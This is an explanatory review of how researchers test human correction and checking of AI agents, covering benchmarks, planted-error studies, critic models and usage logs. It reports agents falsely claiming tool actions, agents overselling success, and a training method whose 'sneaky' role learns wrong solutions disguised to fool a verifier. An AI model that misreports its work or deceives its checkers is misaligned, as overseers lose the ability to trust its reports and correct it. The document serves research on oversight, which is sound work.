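Leaving the user's code alone may not always be a mistake. The tests still measure the original task, but a real user who rewrites seven lines may have changed her mind about what the code should do. An agent that silently reverses her edit would pass SWE-Touch but could anger her. The best response is probably to point out the conflict and ask, which the benchmark's score doesn't reward. Tan and colleagues accept that agents shouldn't automatically keep or undo every edit, and they suggest training agents to ask when necessary.

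SWE-Touch mainly tests whether an agent can resist a bad correction, while the 98.8% figure in RealCLI shows how readily agents follow changed requirements. A useful agent needs both abilities, and training for only one may weaken the other.

### When people give advice

In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), Feng, Sun and colleagues reported large gains from human help. Their benchmark has 20 programming tasks, which take experts more than 1,000 minutes each on average. Agents always had the full requirements, which never changed. In some conditions, a person gave the agent a plan, answered its requests for help up to three times, or did both. The person explained what to do next but refused to write code.

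| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex, tasks passed | Claude Opus 4.6, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Agent tries again using test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human advice during the work | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Human plan and advice | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Compared with the agent working alone, a person's plan and advice added 35 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 45 for Opus 4.6. But the agents achieved most of that gain without a person when they could see which tests had failed and try again. Compared with retrying this way, human help added only 10 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7 for Opus 4.6, or about two tasks and one task out of 20.

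Human input may help more in ordinary work, where nobody has a ready-made set of tests to show the agent. A plan also cut GPT-5.3-Codex's running time to 10.7 minutes, from 26.7 when it corrected itself, with almost the same pass rate. To judge whether planning is worthwhile, the retail chain would also have to count the time somebody spends writing the plan.

### Why the results differ

| Benchmark | What the user contributes | Change in tasks solved |
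|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench | Advice on top of complete requirements | +35 and +45 points |
| RealCLI (Claude Code) | The same requirements in stages, with corrections and probes | −0.6 points on average |
| SWE-Interact | The same requirements in stages, with criticism | −2.5 to −24 points |
| SWE-Touch | A wrong edit | −7.7 points on average |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the users contribute different things. In LongCLI-Bench, people tell the agent something useful that isn't in the specification. In RealCLI and SWE-Interact, an agent working alone starts with everything the user would reveal later, so the user mostly delays information. An agent with a user should probably at best do about as well as one working alone, although criticism can still help it notice mistakes. In SWE-Touch, the user makes the task harder on purpose.

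That doesn't explain why RealCLI found almost no average loss while SWE-Interact found large ones. Both tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, so better models aren't the reason. Its success rate fell from 54.5% to 53.5% in RealCLI and from 50.7% to 26.7% in SWE-Interact. The tasks and the rules for the user differ. RealCLI's user has to deliver every piece of information in full before closing the session, while SWE-Interact's user sometimes left out a requirement. An agent in SWE-Interact could also submit its work before the user had finished.

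Neither comparison fits the analyst's situation. She didn't know the finance department's rule when she wrote her first request, so an agent that had it from the start isn't a realistic alternative. Her real alternative is to say nothing and get a report on the wrong dates. A study of corrections therefore needs a third condition, in which the agent gets the original request and nobody corrects it. Suppose the retail chain runs the refund report many times in each condition and scores every report against the finance department's rule:

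| Condition | Correct reports (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Purchase dates from the start | 80% |
| Correction halfway through | 62% |
| No correction | 10% |

The share of the possible improvement that the correction achieved is

(62 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 74%

The first two conditions alone would show the chain that a late correction loses 18 points, but it would need the third to see that correcting the agent is far better than leaving it alone.

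The chain could then vary when it sends the correction, such as after the first database query in some runs and after the tenth chart in others. It could also give an instruction about online orders earlier and check whether the agent still follows it after the correction. In a few runs, the correction should be wrong, for example by naming a date column that doesn't exist, to see whether the agent points out the error. The chain should also count how many messages it takes to get the report right, much as Wu and colleagues do with their User Correction score.

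## Testing whether people can check the work

An agent can follow the analyst's correction and still give her a wrong report. To catch the mistake, she has to be able to see what the agent did and judge whether it is right. Checking also has to be less trouble for her than the mistake would be. Tests without people can't show whether these conditions are met. For example, RealCLI's understandability and trust scores measure whether an agent reports its work honestly, but nobody has to act on the reports.

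Someone can see an agent's work without being able to judge it. The trace may contain every database query, but that doesn't help an analyst who can't read queries. She may still spot a wrong total because she knows what refunds normally look like, even if she has no idea how the agent got it. Researchers should therefore measure separately whether people can see the work, whether they can judge it, and how much effort checking takes.

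A researcher can test whether people can see what an agent did by asking them which date column it used or whether it made a backup, then comparing their answers with the trace. The agent's own account may mislead them. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) found agents that claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool for it. Software can detect these false claims by comparing them with the trace, but a person who reads only the final answer can't. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software used in the paper.

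The rule for when a question is worth asking (p × L > c) also works for checks, with p as the chance that the work is wrong and c as the cost of the check. It needs one more term, d, the chance that the check finds the error. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 10% of reports are wrong and the analyst spends 300 minutes on repairs and apologies for each one she misses. A 20-minute check that finds 80% of errors saves her an average of 24 minutes of that work, so it is just worth doing. If she is tired and finds only 40%, the check saves an average of 12 minutes, eight fewer than it takes.

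### Planting known errors

To estimate d, the researcher needs work whose errors she knows. Suppose she plants an error in 20 of 100 refund reports, and two analysts each check all 100.

| | Analyst A accepts | Analyst A rejects | Analyst B accepts | Analyst B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report is right (80) | 76 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Report is wrong (20) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

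Both analysts accept 80% of the reports, and 80% of the reports are right. But Analyst A accepts 95% of the right reports and 20% of the wrong ones, while Analyst B accepts 80% of each. Of the reports B accepts, 20% are wrong, the same share as if nobody had checked them.

The number of correct decisions is a better measure (92 for A, 68 for B), but it can mislead too. Someone who accepts everything without reading makes 80 correct decisions here and would make 95 if only five reports were wrong. Researchers should report both the acceptance rate for right work and the rejection rate for wrong work.

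The number of planted errors limits how precise the result can be. With 20 wrong reports, Analyst A's 80% rejection rate has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 246 independent errors. People may also look harder in a test where a fifth of the reports are wrong than at work, where errors are rarer. The researcher therefore shouldn't announce the error rate, and should keep it low if she can include enough reports.

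The errors must also be hard to spot. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI planted errors in code written by ChatGPT:

1. A contractor edits the code to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a review, which gives the researchers an answer key.
3. The contractor runs an AI reviewer on the code up to three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.

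The planted bugs were harder to find and more serious on average than bugs that contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. A study that uses only planted errors may therefore understate how many ordinary ones people catch. The ordinary set is biased toward bugs that people can catch, because contractors had already found all of them, so using both kinds gives a better estimate.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

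In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether 1,626 online workers would catch more errors when the AI explained its answers. They noted that eight earlier studies of explanations had found uplift but no synergy, and that the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the people using them.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI or a phrase chosen by an expert. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Everyone learned the right answer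 after each question.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| Person with the AI's answer, confidence and explanation | 88% |

There was synergy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase it. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and usually less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out. For example, if explanations raise accuracy by one point on the 84% of reviews the AI gets right and lower it by five points on the 16% it gets wrong, overall accuracy hardly changes.

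The evidence on wrong answers is limited, despite the number of participants, because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the logic questions. On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer helped people when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were obvious enough to make people more suspicious.

The explanations that came with the logic questions resemble what people get from a language model today. No program could write good explanations at the time, so a researcher wrote a persuasive argument for each option, including the wrong ones. Participants who accepted a wrong answer had therefore often read a fluent argument for it.

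Asking people whether explanations help isn't a reliable way to find out if they do. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with the best-liked explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but they were no more accurate with the explanations.

### When the reviewer knows less than the system

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI to the people checking it, but people increasingly have to check work they couldn't have done themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed an experiment for this situation. They call it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts:

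1. Choose a task on which the model knows more than non-experts but still makes mistakes that experts can recognise.
2. Have non-experts work with the model to get the best answers they can, with no help from experts.
3. Let experts judge the answers.
4. Change how people work with the model, or how it is trained, and try again.

In the refund example, a store manager who can't write a query would produce the report with the agent, and the finance department would grade it afterwards. The manager can't ask the department for help, because the test is meant to find methods that would still work if nobody knew more than the agent.

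Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, letting people question an unreliable model in conversation. They used two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, with the answer keys in place of experts. According to McAleese and colleagues, people working with the model were more accurate than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say the method worked imperfectly. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to check than a report, because the right answer is always one of the options shown.

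### Models that write critiques

A second model can also help by pointing out possible errors. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what may be wrong with each quoted part. Contractors compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

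The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again using its critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. These answers also had no planted errors, so some contractors may have agreed with a critique that was wrong.

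CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers could adjust the balance by changing how much the system favoured long critiques. The best setting depends on how long a false alarm takes to dismiss. If a critic lists ten problems in the refund report, three of them real, and each takes five minutes to check, the analyst spends about 17 minutes per real error. A list of four problems, two of them real, takes ten minutes per real error but misses one of the three.

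People working with CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They mostly filtered its output, which is useful but doesn't help with errors it misses.

The code in this study was short, and the bugs were mostly in one place. AI reviewers have since become common on much larger projects, where their effect on human reviewers is less clear. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who reported that AI review improved quality and speed. But those who used it had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of code to review, and developers worried about relying on it too much.

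### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

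They then trained the large model together with a much smaller one, the *verifier*, whose job is to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model plays two roles. In the "helpful" role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier also accepts. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions.
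2. Train the large model in both roles against that verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the mix for the next verifier.

In the version that worked best, a solution that the verifier scores above average earns the large model

reward = r × (score − average score)

The average covers the model's other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The value of r is +1 if the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. Any solution that scores below average earns −1. For example, a solution in the helpful role that scores 0.5 above average earns 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The sneaky solutions keep giving the verifier better-disguised mistakes to learn from.

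Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became both more accurate and easier for people to judge in 45 seconds. By the end, people could judge them as well as the original model's solutions, and more of the answers were right. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers, which might reduce the tax.

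Training worked when the verifier's own training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the large model. It became unstable when that share was a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers didn't tune every setting, so these limits are approximate.

The method also trains a model to deceive. People got worse at spotting the sneaky role's mistakes as training went on, though this finding comes from a pilot that the researchers say may be flawed. A developer who uses the method has to make sure the released model never plays the sneaky role.

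This training would be hard to apply to the refund report because it requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable work in subjects without them, but they tested only school maths. Results from checks limited to 45 seconds are also weak evidence of what an analyst could find in 20 minutes.

### Checking long agent tasks

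An agent's trace, unlike a one-page maths solution, can be far too long to read. Kulveit and colleagues point to Docent (Meng et al., 2025), a tool that helps people understand large agent logs, find unusual reasoning or behaviour, and intervene on the system. Researchers could test whether it also helps people judge the work by planting errors in some traces and comparing how well reviewers find them with and without the tool.

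Microsoft Research built an interface that involves the user before, during and after the task. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files, with these steps for the user:

- *Planning.* The agent asks about anything unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan, and nothing happens until she accepts it.
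- *Working together.* She can pause the agent or take over its browser. The agent asks her for help only after its other attempts have failed.
- *Approval.* The agent needs her permission before an action it can't undo, such as a payment.
- *Checking the answer.* She can go through the actions and screenshots for each step, or ask follow-up questions.

Checking a plan takes less time than checking a finished report and can prevent hours of wasted work. The analyst might notice the line "group refunds by the date the money was returned" and change it. But she can only correct what she knows is wrong, and she hadn't heard about the finance department's rule when she accepted the plan.

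*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check the agent's work in Magentic-UI. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to order a pizza, collect recipes, and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the participants and the agent together got 16 wrong, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In one pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, although the cart on the screen next to the log contained only two.

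In a second study, another 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off a web page, and a summary of the plan can hide that mistake.

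The researchers then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. In standard deviations (Hedges' g), the results were:

| Measure | Difference with the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | +0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent's answer when they missed an error | +0.85 |

People found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Still, the increase in confidence resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with explanations. If the study had measured only time and confidence, the new interface would have looked like a success.

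While the agent worked, participants also changed their minds about what counted as a right answer. Planted errors suit questions with one right answer, such as the one about aquarium passes. For open-ended work, a researcher should have participants write down what they want before they see the result, and record any changes.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In all these experiments, checking was the participant's only job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where people had to fit checking in with their other work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the codebase. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212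 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI, so that estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

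The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Together, these figures imply roughly the following for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | After |
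|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the additional code was merged after an approval without comments or with no human review. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

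This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that is merely hard to maintain. The company may have been reviewing too much before, or it may not have found the problems yet.

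Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. A pull request labelled as AI-written was about as likely to get a human review as another by the same developer in the same month. It also took about 20% longer to go from its first human review to being merged. This suggests that volume, more than trust in AI, explains the fall in human review.

Public projects give a similar impression. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. The typical gap in human review between AI-written and other changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.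 A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so AI-written code doesn't always need more revision.

### Whether approval becomes routine

An analyst who gets an agent's thirtieth permission request of the day may approve it after only a quick look, and the company can still say that a person approved it.

Checking appears to get shallower under pressure. Both before and after the increase, the median reviewer at He and colleagues' company commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Developers in *Level Up!* also reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some organisations have given up on human review altogether. One software company, StrongDM, includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to its agents.

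A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 5% of requests are harmful, the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code could come from someone who approves 97% of harmless requests and 17% of harmful ones, or from someone who approves 93% of both. Approvals without comments are just as ambiguous, since a reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. To tell the difference, a company could plant known faults in a few pull requests, or add a few harmful permission requests, and automatically block any that somebody approves.

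He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Reviewers then have more time for the rest, but this works only if the company can predict where the errors are. Suppose 100 changes contain ten errors, and reviewers have time either to skim all 100 and catch 20% of the errors, or to read 20 carefully and catch 80% of the errors in those. Skimming everything finds two errors on average. Reading 20 random changes finds 1.6, because they contain only two errors on average. If the company can pick 20 changes that contain half of all the errors, careful reading finds four.

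## Studying how people direct and correct AI in everyday use

A test with planted errors shows how well the analyst checks reports when she has nothing else to do. A researcher can find out what she does on an ordinary day from the log her agent already keeps, which records what she typed, what the agent did, and when she stopped it.

Researchers turn logs into measures in roughly these steps:

1. *Collect sessions.* Some people agree to publish theirs. Companies can also analyse customers' sessions with software that shows staff only summaries.
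2. *Define categories.* For example, an *interruption* stops the agent while it is working, a *correction* tells it afterwards to do something differently, and an *approval* lets it take an action.
3. *Label a sample by hand.* Two people label the same messages separately and compare their labels.
4. *Label the rest with a model*, after testing it on the hand-labelled sample.
5. *Compare groups*, such as new and experienced users, preferably on similar work.

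In step 3, two people can agree often by luck if there are only a few categories. Cohen's κ allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people judged whether each of 90 messages from the coding sessions in SWE-chat was pushback against the agent. They agreed on 85, or 94.4%, and would have agreed on about half by chance, so κ is (0.944 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.89. So people can apply the definition consistently, but a model may still apply it badly.

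### What developers ask for and how often they object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered sessions from developers who use Entire, a tool that records work with coding agents and links it to the resulting code changes. The developers had chosen to put these records in public projects, and the researchers removed names, email addresses and passwords before releasing the data. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 projects. The figures here come from the September version, which covers 707 projects, with almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages from 589 people.

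The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour (18.2% of messages). Version control (saving and combining changes to the code) came next at 12.6%, followed by writing new code and debugging at 12.1% each. Nearly a third of messages fitted none of the categories. A benchmark that only tests bug fixing leaves out much of this work.

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7% of messages and interrupted the agent after another 4.5%. Pushback includes corrections, rejections ("undo that"), reports that something doesn't work, and changes of requirements. The analyst's switch to purchase dates would therefore count as pushback, even though the agent had done nothing wrong, so the total of about 50% doesn't measure how many replies were bad.

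The labels are also less reliable than the κ of 0.89 suggests. Baumann and colleagues used a small model for this task because it cost much less than the most accurate one. The small model matched the human labels on 79 of 100 messages. If it mislabels pushback and other messages equally often, the true rate of pushback is around 43%. If all 21 mistakes were messages wrongly labeled as pushback, the true rate would be closer to 25%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the model's labels at face value.

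The sessions give some evidence on how often people change what they want, which matters for the argument that they can't specify their work in advance. A model classified the user as mainly a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. Smaller changes, such as a new date column, wouldn't put a user in this category. People also often stepped in after seeing a plan. The agent's signal that its plan was ready made up 0.1% of its tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

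The researchers measured how much of the agent's code people used by replaying each of its edits and comparing the result with the code the developer saved. The saved code kept 59.4% of the lines the agent wrote. Developers deleted most of the rest, but the agent had rewritten some lines itself. Excluding the lines the agent rewrote, the figure is 65.4%.

| Who wrote the saved code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that survived | Possible security flaws added per 1,000 lines |
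|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (at least 99%) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

When the agent wrote nearly everything, users kept more of its code, but a security scanner found about three times as many flaws in it as in jointly written code. This is a reason to doubt that code is good just because users keep it. The comparison is rough, because people may choose different kinds of work for the agent to do alone, and one of the scanner's rules, about automated build settings, accounted for a third of the flaws.

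The survival rate rose from 44.3% in the April version to 59.4% in the September version. Better agents may explain some of that increase, but the mix of projects and agents also changed. For example, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The data exclude sessions whose work the developer abandoned. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each rated zero, the average would be 58.6. The sample is also limited to early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire.

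SWE-chat is still useful because other researchers can check and reuse it. Kim and colleagues took sessions from it for their simulator. They also credit SWE-chat and two 2026 studies by Tang and others for the method of using a model to find the actions that users pushed back on. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research group, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

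### How approval and interruption change with experience

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but she can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
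| Turns in which the user interrupted | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate rises by four percentage points, but that nearly doubles it.

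The figures fit Anthropic's explanation, but they also fit others. People who kept using the product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions, as Anthropic acknowledges. Following the same people over time and comparing similar tasks would help separate these explanations.

Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and to change the requirements in 5%. Many interruptions were therefore not responses to errors, and a researcher who counts them all as corrections will make the agent look worse than it is.

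Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In SWE-chat, users interrupted more often (4.5% of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (about 3%). The two studies covered different users and may have used different definitions. SWE-chat's example of asking for clarification uses a special tool for questions, so its count may leave out questions the agent asked in an ordinary reply.

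Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model to produce the labels. Privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the underlying sessions, so they could only check the labels against internal data. The company argues from this evidence that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but the company sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion. The study shows that experienced users still step in, but not whether they do so at the right moments. Software is also unusually easy to test, as Anthropic notes, while the analyst can't run a test to find out whether her refund report used the right dates.

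### Delegating work or collaborating on it

Anthropic's Economic Index divides use of its models into *automation* and *augmentation*, which the index's web page describes as delegating work to Claude and collaborating with it. A model assigns the labels, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the resulting split, with 52% augmentation. Asking for a finished refund report would presumably count as automation, and working out with Claude which date to use would count as augmentation. The analyst did some of both, which a two-value label can't record.

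The split also depends on which products it covers. The March 2026 edition included both the chat product and direct access for software developers. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it drew on a million conversations from one week in February. Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was moving from collaborative use in the chat product to more automated use elsewhere. Suppose people collaborate on 60 of 100 chat tasks, and 20 of those 60 move to another product and become automated. Augmentation falls from 60% to 50% in chat (40 of the remaining 80 tasks), but to 40% across both products (40 of all 100).

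A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to identify the important decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge whether the person or Claude had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Classifying each decision describes the analyst's position better than giving the whole session a single label, since she chooses the dates and the agent writes the queries.

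The study checked its labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as creating or changing code. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, though two models can make the same mistake. The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Verified success required hard evidence, such as a passing test. Sessions with users rated novice reached it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. But the model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went well. Researchers could avoid this by measuring expertise before the session starts.

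### How often people question an answer

The AI Fluency Index looks for signs of skilled use in ordinary chats. Anthropic (2026) took 9,830 conversations from one week in January, leaving out very short exchanges, and had a model mark whether each of 11 behaviours appeared. In 85.7% of the conversations, people refined their work over several exchanges. According to Anthropic's chart, checking was far less common, with people questioning Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checking facts in 8.7%.

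They checked even less when Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool:

| Behaviour in the conversation | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People may trust work because it looks finished, which would be worrying. Anthropic also suggests that factual accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, or that people may test them elsewhere. The index can't measure 13 of the 24 behaviours in its underlying framework because they happen outside the chat. If an analyst copies a total into a spreadsheet and recomputes it, for example, the index counts her as not having checked it.

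People questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined their work and 3.2% of those in which they didn't, and Anthropic advises people to keep refining on that basis. Conversation length alone could explain some of the gap. If every message had a 3% chance of questioning the reasoning, 6% of two-message conversations and 17% of six-message ones would include such a question. A fairer comparison would use conversations of the same length. The results were stable from day to day and similar across six languages, but a classifier that makes the same mistakes every day would also give stable results.

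### What fewer corrections mean

None of these logs show what people would have done without AI. METR could tell that AI slowed developers down in its first trial only because they also did some tasks without it. A log of just the tasks done with AI would have shown developers accepting code and continuing to use the tool, but not the slowdown. Similarly, the share of an agent's code that survives doesn't show whether the developer saved any time.

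The number of corrections is hard to interpret for another reason. It depends both on how often the agent is wrong and on how many of its errors the person catches. Suppose the analyst receives 100 reports in January and another 100 in June, and corrects only reports that are wrong:

| | January | June, if the agent improved | June, if she checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 20 | 10 | 20 |
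| Share of errors she catches | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Corrections in the log | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong reports she sends on | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Logged corrections halve in both versions of June, but in one she sends her director half as many wrong reports as before, and in the other three times as many. To find out which has happened, the retail chain can have someone carefully recheck a random half of the 92 reports she didn't correct. On average, this would turn up one wrong report if the agent had improved and six if she was checking less. Unlike a test with planted errors, this uses errors that really occur, but it works only if the person rechecking can recognise them.

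Corrections can also fall because people give the agent easier work, so researchers should compare similar tasks and measure success separately. Anthropic's autonomy study partly did this with the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better work by the agent is therefore a more likely explanation than easier tasks, though Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded and could have missed the same errors as the staff.

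More recent evidence from the company raises the concern that people may not have enough attention to keep up with their agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees worked six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same research found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and that setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

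An agent may wait because its user is reading or because she has gone home. Either way, people with this much output can't read all of it closely, so a fall in corrections at such a company would be weak evidence that the agents had improved. Recording which files people opened would help a little by identifying some that nobody checked, but people don't check every file they open.

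## Building and testing systems that interact in real time

An analyst who can't read everything her agents produce might prefer to talk to one while it works, and stop it when something sounds wrong. Typed messages already allow some of this. Speech is harder because it has no equivalent of pressing Enter, so the system has to detect when the speaker has finished.

### How voice systems work out that a person has finished

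OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of voice system. The first used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. The second used a single model that took in and produced audio, but it still had to wait for its turn. The third is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time.

Turn-based systems need a *voice-activity detector* or a similar small model to estimate from silence when the person has finished speaking. The main model starts only after that. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that the detector cuts the user off if it signals the end of the turn too soon and makes the system feel slow if it signals too late. If it waits for 0.6 seconds of silence, for example, it will interrupt anyone who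 pauses longer than that to think, and everyone else will wait at least 0.6 seconds for a reply.

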